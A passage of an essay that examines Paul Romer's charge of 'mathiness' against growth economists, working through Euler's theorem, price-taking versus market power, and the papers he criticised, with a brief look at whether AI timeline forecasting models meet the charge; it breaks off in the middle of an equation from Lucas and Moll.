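# Mathiness: Paul Romer's charge against growth economics, and whether AI forecasting models deserve it

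## What Romer meant by mathiness

The economist Paul Romer coined the word "mathiness" in 2015 for academic writing in which equations and prose appear to support one another but do not. He introduced it in a five-page paper in the May issue of the *American Economic Review* and aimed it at several leading theorists of economic growth, his own field. Three years later he shared the Nobel prize in economics for his work on how new technology drives growth. The paper started an argument among economists, some of it about whether the accusation was fair and a good deal of it about what the word meant.

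Mathiness looks like ordinary mathematical theory because both mix words with symbols. Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, says that mathiness differs by leaving "ample room for slippage" between an English sentence and the equation it paraphrases, and between a claim about a model and a claim about the world. Suppose an author writes down a variable q, names it "trust", proves that output rises with q, and concludes that governments should foster trust. The proof may be flawless, but only the name "trust" connects it to the recommendation, since the algebra would be the same if the author had named q "sugar". Until someone explains how to measure q, no data could count against the conclusion.

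### Solow's "capital"

Romer's example of mathematical theory done properly is Robert Solow's theory of growth. It centres on a production function, a rule that gives the amount of output for any amounts of the inputs. Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, wrote it as Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. People in the model save a fixed fraction s of output, and their savings add to the capital stock, so K grows at the rate sY. In the model, "capital" can therefore only mean accumulated output that nobody consumed and that now helps to produce more.

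The word "capital" also refers to things outside the model. Romer pointed to the capital figures in a country's national accounts and to the machines and buildings that anyone can see. So a sentence such as "a country that saves more will end up with more capital per worker" can be translated fully into symbols, and an economist can then test it against data. Romer's second example was Gary Becker's "human capital", the skills that people acquire through schooling and training, which also connects to both the mathematics and the world. He contrasted these terms with "location", an input in a 2010 model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, for which he could find no unit of measurement and nothing that a person could observe.

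On this view, a good theory changes what people measure. In *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker*, a blog post written during the quarrel, Romer recalled that Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches took up the measurement questions that Solow's model raised, and that official statistics now reflect their results. He offered to bet $10,000 that "location" would never lead to a revision of the official American statistics.

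Romer's post was a reply to Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, who had asked for more evidence that the theory in the McGrattan–Prescott paper was any worse than Solow's or Becker's. Smith noted that Solow's model was not very explicit about the "residual", the part of growth that capital and labour leave unexplained. He had a point, since nobody observes the residual directly and economists compute it as whatever is left over. Brad DeLong, defending Solow in Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, “Mathiness”, and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations…* (2015), conceded that the model mostly shows which explanations of growth fail, but counted this as a merit. Romer answered that Solow's theory is like a coherent, low-resolution map, to which later economists could add detail (his own work on technology was one attempt to fill in the residual), whereas nobody can add detail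 to a scribble. This reply works for capital, the word he had chosen as his example, but it would be a stretch to extend it to every term in Solow's theory.

### The growth economics behind the quarrel

Growth theory tries to explain why output per person keeps rising over generations. The Stanford growth theorist Jones (2019) noted in *Paul Romer* that output per person in the United States has risen by about 2 per cent a year for some 150 years. At that rate it doubles roughly every 35 years. Saving alone cannot explain this. In the standard case of Solow's model, each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. A country that saves a constant share of its income therefore eventually saves just enough to equip new workers, and output per worker levels off. Any further rise has to come from better technology, which Solow's model takes as given.

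Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) explained technology within the model as the work of firms that seek new designs for profit. Romer borrowed two terms from public finance to describe what is unusual about a design.

A good is *nonrival* if any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Romer's example is the design for a computer disk drive. Engineers may spend 10,000 hours on it, but the firm does not need to repeat that work when it builds a second factory. The factory is rival, and so is a worker's ability to add, since the worker cannot be in two places at the same time. Jones gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of salts, sugar and water that saves children from dying of diarrhoea and can be used for any number of them at once.

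A good is *excludable* if its owner can stop others from using it, wholly or in part. Patents make inventions excludable, and encryption does the same for software. Most rival goods are excludable too, though a parking space at a shopping centre is hardly excludable in practice, because guarding it would cost more than it is worth. Basic scientific research is at the other extreme, nonrival and open to all. Commercial designs fall in between, because they are nonrival but their owners can keep some of the benefit, though seldom all of it.

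People often confuse rivalry with excludability. In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer described a young macroeconomist who was almost astonished to hear someone distinguish them. Nonrivalry is a fact about what production makes possible, while excludability depends on the rules a society chooses. A legislature can make a drug formula excludable by granting a patent, but it can't make the formula rival.

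The remaining two terms describe markets. *Price-taking* is the assumption that no buyer or seller can influence the market price. A wheat farmer comes close, since she can sell as much or as little as she likes at that day's price. *Monopolistic competition* describes a market of many firms, each with some power over the price of its own product. In Romer's 1990 model, a firm pays once for a design and recovers that cost by selling the new good for more than each unit costs to make. Other firms can enter with their own designs, so the typical design only earns back its cost over its lifetime. Romer chose this kind of market because a price-taking firm would have nothing left to pay for the design.

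By 2015 growth theorists had disagreed for about two decades over which of these assumptions should underlie a theory of ideas. Romer compared the two camps to astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the solar system and astronomers who put the sun there, with his own camp as the latter. But his complaint was about how the other side argued for price-taking models. When he announced the paper in *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, he wrote that he did not mean to explain yet again why those models are too restrictive.

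### What the charge leaves out

Many readers missed this, so Romer soon published a clarification, *Mathiness and Academic Identity*. He took the blame for the confusion, on the principle that the writer is at fault when a reader misunderstands. He then gave readers a quiz of six true-or-false statements about his views, all of them false. One was that he was angry; he explained that he was worried. The other five show the limits of his charge.

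Romer did not count mistakes as mathiness. He found a flaw in a proof from a 2009 paper by Robert Lucas, one of the economists he was accusing. In the original article, he wrote that anyone who does mathematics makes such mistakes and that this one was not a sign of mathiness.

Abstraction does not count either, nor do assumptions that nobody could believe. The same paper by Lucas assumes that someone alive today already knows everything that anyone will ever know. This is absurd as a description of the world, but Romer thought it reasonable to build a model on it, because working through the logic of an odd assumption can teach something even if the model turns out to be a dead end. He had thrown out his own first growth model after learning what he could from it. Solow had opened his 1956 article in the same spirit, with the remark that "all theory depends on assumptions which are not quite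 true". He also warned that a result is suspect if it depends sensitively on one crucial assumption and that assumption is dubious. This is a serious objection to a model, but it differs from Romer's, because a theorist can state a dubious crucial assumption openly and reason from it correctly.

Romer wanted economists to use more mathematics, because using it correctly forces a writer to define words and stick to the definitions. He was not asking them to swap austere axiomatic mathematics for the looser kind that physicists and engineers use. The politics he had in mind was academic, meaning loyalty to a group and its methods. He was not accusing anyone of covertly bringing right-wing policies into economics, and he expected the outcome of this academic politics to have no effect on government.

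In his clarification, Romer criticizes a style that lets writers draw invalid inferences from a model and so persuade readers, and themselves, of the conclusions. The macroeconomist David Andolfatto (2015) thought this softened Romer's original position, and the clarification does differ from the article. The article describes two links that can fail, one between words and symbols and one between theory and observation. The clarification is mainly about faulty inference, and it explicitly exempts models that may never help anyone understand data. The most likely way to reconcile this with Romer's complaint that "location" has no unit is that an unmeasurable variable is harmless inside a model but becomes a problem once its author uses it to make statements about real countries, as McGrattan and Prescott did. Romer objected that they assumed, without giving a reason, that a nation's supply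 of location is proportional to its population, which left it unclear whether an extra retiree adds as much location as an extra five-year-old.

These limits matter because people soon began to use the word more loosely. In June 2015, Andolfatto doubted that it had a precise, commonly accepted definition. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, a review of that year's debate, discussed Romer's paper alongside the much older shift in economics from discursive books to equations, which Romer did not want to reverse. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) describes mathiness as the use of mathematics to distract from underlying ideological stances, which is close to the reading Romer had rejected two years earlier.

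Machine-learning researchers also took up the word. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) quotes Romer and starts, as he did, with the tangling of formal and informal claims, but it extends the term to equations meant to impress. One of its authors recalls a senior colleague telling him that his paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. Such padding is a fault, but a padded paper's conclusions may still all be valid. *Publish and Perish* (2019), a critique of macroeconomic theory, gives a definition nearer to Romer's, in which mathiness is a narrative that describes something other than how the formal model works, or even the opposite. But this definition also includes the writer's motives, such as getting published and finding allies, which a reader can rarely establish from the text.

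Romer's narrow sense of mathiness is worth keeping because a reader can check whether it applies. Under looser senses, almost any model would qualify, since every model simplifies and most contain equations that some readers find intimidating. To make Romer's charge, a critic has to identify a particular sentence and show that the equation or measurement behind it does not support it. Whether a forecast comes true does not settle the charge, because sound reasoning from false assumptions can produce a wrong forecast, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

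Forecasts of artificial intelligence now rest partly on equations from growth theory. A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of a company's programming. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI improves once it does much of the research. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, combines the two, running from the automation of coding through "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) to superintelligence. The group acknowledges that only some of the model's parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, cuts the number of parameters from 33 to eight. Its author, Thomas Kwa, describes the assumptions behind their values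 as "basically educated guesses". Romer's charge applies to the links between a model's words and its equations, not to openly labelled assumptions like these. The questions it raises are whether "research taste" or "the fraction of AI research that is automated" stands for anything measurable, and whether the dates that readers take away follow from the mathematics or only from the words around it.

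## Why ideas and price-taking are hard to combine

Romer gave the firms in his 1990 model some market power because, he argued, a price-taking firm would have no money left to pay for a design. His argument relies on one premise about production, another about how firms hire, and a calculus result from the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler.

### Replication and Euler's theorem

A company that wants to double its output of an antibiotic could build a second, identical laboratory with equally skilled chemists and the same ingredients. Jones, who uses this example, points out that the company would not have to invent the antibiotic again, because the instructions are nonrival. Doubling the rival inputs is therefore enough to double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. In *Market Power versus Price-taking in Economic Growth*, the growth economist Dietz Vollrath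 applied the same reasoning to a whole economy by asking readers to imagine a perfect replica of the Earth.

In the production function Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3), K is capital, L is labour and A is an index of the ideas in use. If A = 2, K = 27 and L = 8, output is 2 × 27^(1/3) × 8^(2/3) = 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Doubling capital and labour doubles output to 48. Doubling A as well raises output to 96. Constant returns to the rival inputs, capital and labour, therefore imply increasing returns to capital, labour and ideas together.

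A price-taking firm hires workers until one more would add only as much to output as the wage. It chooses capital the same way, so each input is paid its marginal product, which is the output added by one more unit. For labour this is (2/3)·Y/L = 2, so the eight workers earn 16. For capital it is (1/3)·Y/K = 8/27, so the 27 units of capital earn 8. These payments add up to 24, the whole of output, so nothing is left to pay for the idea, even though output would be only 12 if A were 1.

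The numbers are not a special case. Constant returns mean that F(A, λK, λL) = λF(A, K, L) for every positive λ. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ, and then setting λ to 1, gives

K·∂F/∂K + L·∂F/∂L = F.

The left side is the total bill for capital and labour when each earns its marginal product, and the right side is output. The two are equal by Euler's theorem under constant returns. A firm that also had to buy the idea would therefore lose whatever it paid for the idea. If the idea also earned its marginal product (12 per unit of A, so 24 in all), the firm would owe 48 but produce only 24.

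Jones credits Karl Shell with stating this problem clearly in 1973, before Romer. Shell used the replication argument and saw that payments to ordinary inputs would exhaust output, but he did not manage to build a satisfying growth model on it.

### Vollrath's trilemma

In June 2015, in the middle of the quarrel, Vollrath restated the result as three claims that cannot all be true. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) reprinted the core of his post:

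- Production has constant returns to scale in rival inputs.
- Nonrival inputs, such as ideas, receive some portion of output.
- Rival inputs earn their marginal product.

Any two of these can hold together. In *The Assumptions in Growth Theory*, Romer called the trilemma "crystal clear" and thought the economist Pietro Peretto deserved some of the credit. Romer keeps constant returns because of the replication argument, and payment for ideas because innovators visibly make money, so he gives up the claim that capital and labour earn their marginal product. In the numerical example, a firm that sells its product for 20 per cent more than marginal cost would pay capital and labour 24/1.2 = 20 and have 4 left for the idea.

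The economists Romer accused drop other claims. Lucas drops the claim that ideas are paid for, as do Michele Boldrin and David Levine in a 2008 paper on innovation under competition. McGrattan and Prescott drop constant returns in the ordinary rival inputs by adding "location" as another rival input. Vollrath argued that the mathiness is the attempt to hide which claim an author has dropped.

### Spillovers or mark-ups

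Growth theorists have mostly dealt with Euler's theorem in one of two ways. The older one, which goes back to the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, keeps price-taking. In Romer's notation, a firm produces g(X)·f(x), where x stands for the firm's own inputs and X for the inputs of its whole industry. Each firm is too small to change X, so it takes g(X) as given. It has constant returns to the inputs it controls, and paying for them uses up all its revenue. The industry as a whole has increasing returns, because its growth raises g(X) for every firm. Economists call this *external increasing returns*. Romer's first growth model worked this way. Econ-ARK's *The Romer (1986) Model of Growth*, a set of teaching notes, writes a firm's output in that model as A·F(k, l), where k and l are the firm's own capital and labour and A is common to the whole economy.

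Romer came to see two faults in this approach. First, it gives no way to decide how far a spillover reaches. Workers might have to meet face to face, or only live in the same country. Second, if g(X) represents ideas, those ideas must be completely nonexcludable, so nobody gains by looking for a new idea or by taking an existing one to another country. "Discovery and diffusion have to happen by accident," Romer wrote. Jones says much the same of older learning-by-doing models, in which technology improves as a by-product of ordinary production.

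The other approach is monopolistic competition, in which the mark-up on a new good covers the cost of finding its design. The profit also gives the design's owner a reason to spread it, since a company with a good telephone design earns more by selling in a second country. But the mark-up also means that some people go without a product that would have cost little to supply.

Neither route generally leads to an efficient market. Jones notes that on both, at least one input earns less than it contributes to society. The two routes can also be combined. Even in Romer's 1990 model, researchers learn from earlier ideas without paying for them, which is a spillover of the older kind. The abstract of *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (1990) says only that price-taking "in all markets" cannot be sustained, which leaves room for it in many markets.

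### The mobile-phone calculation

Romer fought hard over market power, but he thought its effects were minor compared with those of nonrivalry. He complained that loyalty to price-taking had made economists slower to take up nonrivalry, the more important idea. He compared the two effects using the example of mobile phones, which went from none in 1970 to more than 6 billion by 2015.

Suppose that each person values a little more phone service at q^(−1/2) when she already has q units, and that each unit costs 1 to supply once the design exists. If the price is m times that cost, she buys until q^(−1/2) = m, so she ends up with 1/m² units. These are worth 2/m to her and cost 1/m² to supply. For N people, the surplus of value over cost is

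S = ((2m − 1)/m²)·N.

With no mark-up (m = 1), the surplus is N. Doubling the price (m = 2) reduces it to 0.75N. Increasing the number of people from 10^2 in a village to 10^10 in a connected world market multiplies the surplus by 10^8.

Romer's comparison is fair even though he only doubles the price while multiplying the number of users by a hundred million. An unrestrained monopolist facing this demand curve would choose a mark-up of 2, so the factor of 0.75 measures all the harm that monopoly does in the example. The result does not depend much on the particular curves. In the appendix to his paper, Romer lets the cost of supply rise with quantity and derives a surplus that grows as N raised to the power a(1 + b)/(a + b), where a governs the slope of demand and b the slope of supply. With a = 1/2, this power never falls below 1/2, and at that limit the same growth in users still multiplies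 the surplus by 10^4. If buyers respond more strongly to price, say with a = 0.2 and a constant cost of supply, doubling the price would leave only about 19 per cent of the surplus, but a monopolist facing those buyers would choose a mark-up of 1.25 and leave about 74 per cent.

The calculation leaves out the cost of designing the phone. With m = 2, each person buys a quarter of a unit at 1 above cost, so the seller earns N/4, the most that a private firm could recover for the design. That is 25 in the village and 2.5 billion in the world market. With m = 1, the seller earns nothing, however many people want phones. Romer's factors compare surpluses from a phone that somebody has already designed, but market power matters more when the mark-up determines whether anyone designs it.

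### Andolfatto's counterexample

Andolfatto argued that a growth model can include nonrival, partially excludable ideas and still treat everyone as a price-taker. His example was his own work with Glenn MacDonald, *Technology Diffusion and Aggregate Dynamics* (1998), in which growth comes from individuals' efforts to innovate or to use other people's innovations. In the working-paper version, he and MacDonald attribute the main features of post-war American growth to technologies that differ in how much they improve on existing methods and in how hard they are to acquire.

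Andolfatto also described an extension of the model in which a discovery spreads quickly to a small group of firms, still large enough that none of them can influence the price. These leaders earn profits while other firms work to imitate them, and the imitation produces the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow as they spread. He said he had assumed price-taking for convenience and doubted that a short-lived monopoly would have changed the main results.

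In *Euler's Theorem Denialism*, Romer compared this to a physicist's claim to have built a perpetual motion machine. He wrote that no model can have a competitive equilibrium with price-taking and partially excludable nonrival goods. Andolfatto and MacDonald openly assume constant returns in rival inputs, so in Romer's view they had ruled out the one way around the theorem that other authors had tried. But Romer argued entirely from the theorem and did not identify a step in the model that fails. He admitted that he could not see how Andolfatto hoped to get around the proof.

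Andolfatto suggested an answer in the comments under his post, where he recalled thinking of the ideas as "non-rival, yet embodied in people", with costly learning to stop them from spreading at once. The working hours of someone who has spent a year mastering a technique are rival. While few people have the skill, those hours command a high wage, which in a price-taking market equals their marginal product. Payments to capital, ordinary labour and skilled labour then use up all output, as Euler's theorem requires, leaving nothing for the technique itself.

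The leading firms in the extension can be read the same way. A price-taking firm with a better technique and constant returns would want to expand without limit, so some rival input must limit its size, most plausibly the time of the people who know the technique. Andolfatto called the leaders' profits a return on their "knowledge capital". Jones argues more generally that human capital, costly training and inputs in fixed supply are all rival inputs and do not change Romer's result. If the 1998 model works this way, it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

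The Andolfatto–MacDonald model does, however, count against Romer's claim that under price-taking discovery and diffusion happen only by accident. People in the model innovate and imitate on purpose, because those who learn first earn more until the rest catch up. Price-taking rules out payment for the idea itself, but people still have a reason to acquire it as long as copying is slow or expensive. They no longer have that reason when the idea is a formula that anyone can copy in a minute.

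Romer had expected opponents to argue that an idea produces nothing until it combines with somebody's skill, and that there are therefore no nonrival inputs. He replied that land produces no food without labour, yet nobody infers that land does not exist. This refutes the extreme position, but Romer was wrong to accuse the economist Nick Rowe of laying the groundwork for it. In a reply that TheMoneyIllusion's *Further thoughts on Paul Romer* quotes, Rowe pointed to his own post about an economy in which *all* goods are nonrival. Romer's comparison with land also does not answer Andolfatto's milder point, that skilled people can profit from an idea while few others have learned it.

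### Waldmann's objection

The economist Robert Waldmann objected to the analogy with physics. The second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines, is a hypothesis about the world, and one working machine would refute it. Euler's theorem is a mathematical result that relates a function to its slopes, and it has consequences for wages and profits only once an economist adds assumptions about how firms behave.

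One such assumption is that firms maximise profits. Waldmann imagined a company whose production division takes last month's price as given and produces as much as is profitable at that price, while the sales division quietly cuts the price until everything sells. The company has market power and fails to use it. Romer, in *Reactions to "Denialism"*, did not dispute this. He claimed only that the logic of Euler's theorem applies if an economist assumes a competitive equilibrium, which by definition includes profit maximisation. He thought anyone who prefers a different assumption should state it and reason from there. He also granted that the analogy was imperfect, because physicists regard statistical mechanics as a reliable guide to everyday life, while he did not think that competitive equilibrium described an economy with innovators. Waldmann accepted the correction and apologised for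 an "incorrect quibble".

His other example is harder to dismiss, because everyone in it does maximise profits. A vast number of inventors have the same idea at once. Together they can make at most 2 units of a new good, which cost 1 each to make and sell for 3. No single inventor can affect the price, so each produces all she can, and together they earn (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. (Waldmann put the profit at 2, apparently a slip.) Output abruptly stops rising at the capacity limit, so the materials have no well-defined marginal product there, and the usual rule that inputs earn their marginal product does not apply. Boldrin and Levine had appealed to capacity constraints for the same purpose.

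Romer's article answers this kind of case by arguing that any apparent surplus over cost is really payment to a rival input in fixed supply. Here that input is capacity. An inventor with twice the capacity would earn twice as much, so the 4 is what 2 units of capacity earn. An inventor with the idea but no capacity would earn nothing, and she couldn't sell the idea because so many others would be offering it. Waldmann himself called it crazy to assume that infinitely many people have the same idea simultaneously. But a single inventor could influence the price, which would violate the assumption that nobody can.

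The remaining premise is constant returns, and a post on the blog Information Transfer Economics gave a case in which it fails. A group of computers works much faster once their combined memory can hold the whole problem, so over some range doubling the computers more than doubles the output. This is a fair objection to replication as a universal law, but it makes price-taking even harder to sustain. With increasing returns in the rival inputs alone, paying each input its marginal product would cost more than total output.

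To leave something over for ideas, a price-taking theory needs decreasing returns, so that a second, identical laboratory somehow produces less than the first. If the exponents on capital and labour were 0.3 and 0.6, the two would receive 90 per cent of output. The remaining 10 per cent would not necessarily be payment for ideas. As the economist KC Border shows in *Growth Accounting*, any production function can be turned into one with constant returns by adding an extra input and holding it fixed. Here the extra input would have an exponent of 0.1 and receive the remaining 10 per cent. While it stays fixed, economists cannot tell from output and the other inputs which function is the true one. They could call the remainder a return to ideas, rent on land, or rent on something no one has measured. McGrattan and Prescott's "location" plays the role of this extra input.

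Romer's impossibility result therefore holds under certain conditions, which he stated more fully in his replies than in his more heated arguments. If firms maximise profits and take prices as given, and if production has constant returns once all rival inputs are counted, then owning an idea brings in nothing beyond what the owner's rival inputs earn. An innovator can still earn income from skill, capacity and a head start. But if a paper reports that ideas themselves earn income under these conditions, its list of rival inputs either omits one or includes one that needs explaining.

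## The accused papers and where their words leave their equations

Romer based his accusation on five papers. None of their authors appears to have answered him in public, so their defence has to come from the papers themselves and from other economists. The accusation is stronger against some of the papers than others. One makes a claim in words that its mathematics contradicts, while in another it is hard to find a faulty sentence.

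### "Location" in McGrattan and Prescott

Between 1982 and 2006, the foreign subsidiaries of American companies seemed to earn 9.4 per cent a year after tax, and foreign companies' subsidiaries in the United States only 3.2 per cent. In *Technology Capital and the US Current Account*, McGrattan and Prescott (2010) argued that much of this gap comes from the way statisticians measure returns. Companies deduct most of their spending on research, brands and organisation from current profits, as if it were an ordinary cost. A foreign company still building up its American business therefore reports low profits, while an established American company abroad reports high ones because it uses know-how it paid for earlier or at home. In the 2008 working paper version, they attribute over 60 per cent of the gap to this mismeasurement.

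They call know-how that a company can use in many places at once "technology capital". In their model a country has N locations, companies own M units of technology capital, and Z is a bundle of labour and other capital. Each unit of technology capital, such as the Wal-Mart brand, can support one operation at each location, which makes N × M operations in all. An operation that uses z units of the bundle produces A·z^(1−φ), so its returns diminish. Dividing Z evenly among the operations gives

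Y = A·(NM)^φ·Z^(1−φ).

McGrattan and Prescott set φ at 0.07. Labour and other capital receive 93 per cent of output, and the owners of technology capital receive the other 7 per cent. The owners receive this share only because the model limits operations to one per location. Without that limit, a company could escape diminishing returns by opening more stores on the same spot. Locations earn nothing, although doubling N adds as much output as doubling M.

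In the model, the number of locations is proportional to population, with the constant of proportionality set at 1. Read literally, this gives the United States some 300 million locations, with a Wal-Mart at each. Romer mocked the example and concluded that Wal-Mart must be using more than 300 million units of technology capital. That looks like a misreading, at least of the 2008 equations, in which Wal-Mart is a single unit of technology capital used at every location. The choice of constant is also harmless, because another value would only change A, and only comparisons between countries matter.

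The working paper does give the reason Romer found missing for tying locations to population, which is that a multinational can set up more operations in the United States, where there are many consumers, than in Belgium, where there are few. But this reason doesn't fit the model, because McGrattan and Prescott assume a single good that companies ship freely anywhere in the world. A company could therefore serve American consumers from Belgium, and the number of people living near a plant would make no difference to it. Romer made a similar complaint about a sentence in a 2009 article by McGrattan and Prescott that justifies the assumption by saying that locations correspond to markets. He wrote that he could have made sense of this in a model of spatial competition, but that it means nothing in a model of perfect competition.

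The paper does give values for N, which it takes from population figures. The rest of the world (the countries that trade and invest with the United States on any scale) had 8.2 times as many people as the United States in 1960, 9.4 times as many in 1990 and 9 times as many by 2006. N is therefore measured in people, though the word "location" has no unit. With φ at 0.07, doubling N alone raises output by about 5 per cent. The word "location" makes this odd assumption about people sound like a fact about geography. If the paper had used "population" throughout, readers would have asked at once why extra people should raise output when they bring no extra labour or capital.

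Much of the accounting argument does not depend on what a location is. Profits from unrecorded know-how would distort reported returns regardless of how the know-how earned them. Romer's objection is stronger against the paper's claim that opening a country to foreign companies raises output "as if there were increasing returns when in fact there are none", because that claim depends on N.

### A sole supplier who takes the price as given

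Romer criticised a 2008 article by Boldrin and Levine. An earlier version, *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2002), describes an innovator who pays a cost C to make the first unit of a new good, such as a book or a song. Whoever owns a unit can either consume it or use it to make copies, which are ready in the next period. There are no patents or copyrights. The innovator sells the first unit for a price q₀, equal to the discounted value of all the consumption that the unit and its copies will provide, so she innovates if q₀ is at least C.

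On the standard view, free and instant copying would drive q₀ to zero. Boldrin and Levine point out that only one unit exists at the start, however fast people can copy it later, so impatient buyers will pay for early access and keep q₀ above a fixed minimum. Their examples are hardcover books and the first run of a film in cinemas.

Romer objected that the innovator is at first a monopolist, yet the authors assume she takes the price as given. Suppose a publisher holds the only 100 copies of a book and could sell all of them at 3 each or 60 of them at 6 each. As a price-taker, she would sell all 100 and earn 300. If she recognized that she could influence the price, she would sell 60 and earn 360. Economists normally defend price-taking by pointing to a large number of sellers, and here there is only one. Romer complained that "perfectly competitive" has an established link to one set of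 mathematical results and that the authors attached it to the opposite set.

Their justification starts from the claim that "only ideas embodied in people, machines or goods have economic value". A theorem is useful to someone only after she has spent time learning it, and a program only after it occupies memory on her computer, so each copy is rival. Copying may be very cheap, but they argued that even a tiny amount of rivalry overturns the standard result. *Quality Ladders, Competition and Endogenous Growth* (Boldrin and Levine, 2009) later described the aim of their earlier work as showing that competitive innovation is possible when capacity is limited. They also cited the history of memory chips, where shipments of each generation build up gradually while its price falls at a roughly constant rate.

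Price-taking is a cautious assumption for that aim, because an innovator who can recover her costs while ignoring her market power can certainly recover them by using it. The 2002 draft makes much the same observation about a model by Hellwig and Irmen, in which innovation happens without the innovator exploiting a monopoly.

But Boldrin and Levine also concluded that competition produces an efficient outcome when the new good can be made in any quantity, however small, and that patents and copyrights do harm. Here the assumption is no longer cautious, because an actual sole supplier would hold back some copies, making the outcome inefficient. How much this matters depends on how soon her customers start selling copies of their own. Her monopoly hardly matters if they need only a week, but it resembles a patent if they need ten years. The gap Romer found therefore does little damage to the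 claim that innovation can happen without patents, but much more to the claim that society would be better off without them.

### Lucas on books, and Mr. Googolplex

In *Ideas and Growth* (2009), Lucas built a model in which people become more productive by meeting others who know more. Before extending the model to schooling, he wrote that some knowledge is embodied in books, blueprints and machines, and that adding such capital to a growth model "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer called this false. Any growth model in which the variety of capital goods keeps expanding, or their quality keeps improving, is a counterexample.

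Andolfatto replied that this was a dispute about wording. He stressed the words "by itself" and asked whether the dispute would be settled if Lucas had written "necessarily" instead. He would have preferred Romer to criticise the model's internal logic.

Lucas's sentence can mean either that embodied knowledge never sustains growth or that it does not always do so. The second claim is true, as Solow's model shows, but it does not justify leaving books out of Lucas's own model. Only the first would justify that, and it is false.

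Romer then criticised the model's internal logic in *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters*. If all knowledge already exists, as Lucas assumed, then somebody, whom Romer named Mr. Googolplex, must be a googolplex times as productive as the average worker (a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). When Mr. Googolplex runs into someone in a hallway and explains what he knows, that person's productivity rises by about the same factor. Growth stays moderate only because he meets so few people. If he wrote his explanation down and posted a copy to everyone, total output would rise by a factor of a googolplex. He and his readers would have every reason to do this, and economists normally assume that people act on such reasons. Romer concluded that Lucas's remark about books drew attention to what books do in other people's models and away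 from what they would do in this one.

A defender could answer that an ordinary worker would not understand the book. Lucas and Moll later explored this possibility in a similar model in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (2014). In one variation, a person's chance of learning from someone falls as the gap between them widens, though never below a certain floor. The long-run growth rate is proportional to that floor, so growth continues only if ordinary people have some chance of learning from others, however far ahead those others are. If someone that far ahead can explain what he knows in conversation, it's hard to see why he could not do it in print.

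Lucas's paper also contains the faulty proof that Romer exempted from his charge. The proof requires α/γ to be less than 1, but an equation on the same page, γ = αγ/(γ + δ), implies that α = γ + δ. Since all three parameters are positive, α/γ must be greater than 1. Romer took this as evidence that the referees and editors had not checked the algebra.

### Lucas and Moll and the order of two limits

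Romer devoted more space to Lucas and Moll than to anyone else. In their model, people divide their time between producing goods and looking for others to learn from. The model has no firms, markets or prices, so the dispute over price-taking has little direct bearing on its equations.

The disputed argument uses a simple version in which each person meets someone at random at a constant rate of α times a year and copies that person's productivity if it is higher. For any productivity level z, let R be the number of people above z divided by the number at or below it. As people at or below z learn from people above it, R grows at the rate α. The median worker's productivity is the level at which R = 1, so it keeps rising as long as every level has somebody above it.

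Lucas and Moll ensure that there always is by assuming that the initial share of people above z is k·z^(−1/θ) when z is large (a Pareto tail). For large z, R is then close to k·z^(−1/θ)·e^(αt). Setting this equal to 1 gives a median of (k·e^(αt))^θ, which grows at the rate αθ. They set θ to 0.5 based on evidence on American earnings, so growth of 2 per cent a year requires α to be 0.04, or one meeting every 25 years.

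Taken literally, this means that all knowledge already exists at the start. Lucas and Moll recognised that some readers would struggle with this idea and offered an alternative in which the best productivity at the start is finite, but each person also draws ideas from outside the economy at an average rate of β a year. They wrote that this version is "observationally equivalent" to the original even if new knowledge arrives at an "arbitrarily low frequency".

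Economists usually call two theories observationally equivalent when no data could tell them apart. Romer showed that data could easily tell these two apart. A toy formula, much simpler than anything in the paper, makes the point:

g = 2% × (1 − e^(−βt)).

Here g is the growth rate in year t. If β = 0.01, growth in year 300 is about 1.90 per cent. If β = 0.0001, it is about 0.06 per cent, and the economy has hardly changed in three centuries. Yet growth eventually approaches 2 per cent for both values.

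The formula's long-run growth rate depends on whether t goes to infinity or β goes to zero first. If t goes to infinity first, growth is 2 per cent for every positive β, and it stays there as β goes to zero. If β goes to zero first, growth is zero in every year, and it stays there as t goes to infinity. Lucas and Moll relied on the first calculation. Romer proved that the second gives zero in their model too. For any number of years and any positive growth rate, however small, growth stays below that rate for the whole period if β is low enough. He argued that because people can observe growth only at finite dates, its limit as time goes to infinity is not an observation.

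Late in their paper, Lucas and Moll define observational equivalence as identical behaviour in the very long run, and their introduction applies the phrase to "asymptotic behavior". But the passage Romer quoted, where a reader troubled by the assumption would look for reassurance, omits this qualification. This is slippage in Romer's sense, because the phrase has a much stronger meaning without the qualification.

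The physicist Jason Smith thought Romer was the one guilty of mathiness. He argued that the only time scale in the growth process is 1/β, the typical wait for new knowledge, so it makes sense to look at dates much later than that. Taking β to zero first, in his view, describes an unrealistic economy in which new knowledge never arrives. He is right that only the product βt matters in the toy formula, because halving β and doubling t leaves g unchanged.

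But the two economies look alike only when βt is large, and an "arbitrarily low" β can be so small that βt is tiny at every date in recorded history. Lucas and Moll needed to state Smith's condition. The starting date isn't arbitrary either, because the alternative version begins at a definite moment when the best productivity is finite.

Lucas and Moll's actual equation is kinder to them than the toy formula is, because it contains a second time scale, set by α. For any z above the best initial productivity, R starts at zero. A few outside ideas make it slightly positive, and from then on it multiplies as people copy one another. The exact solution in Lucas and Moll's appendix implies that, when β is small,

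R ≈ (β/α)·(1 − G(z))·(e^(αt) − 1),

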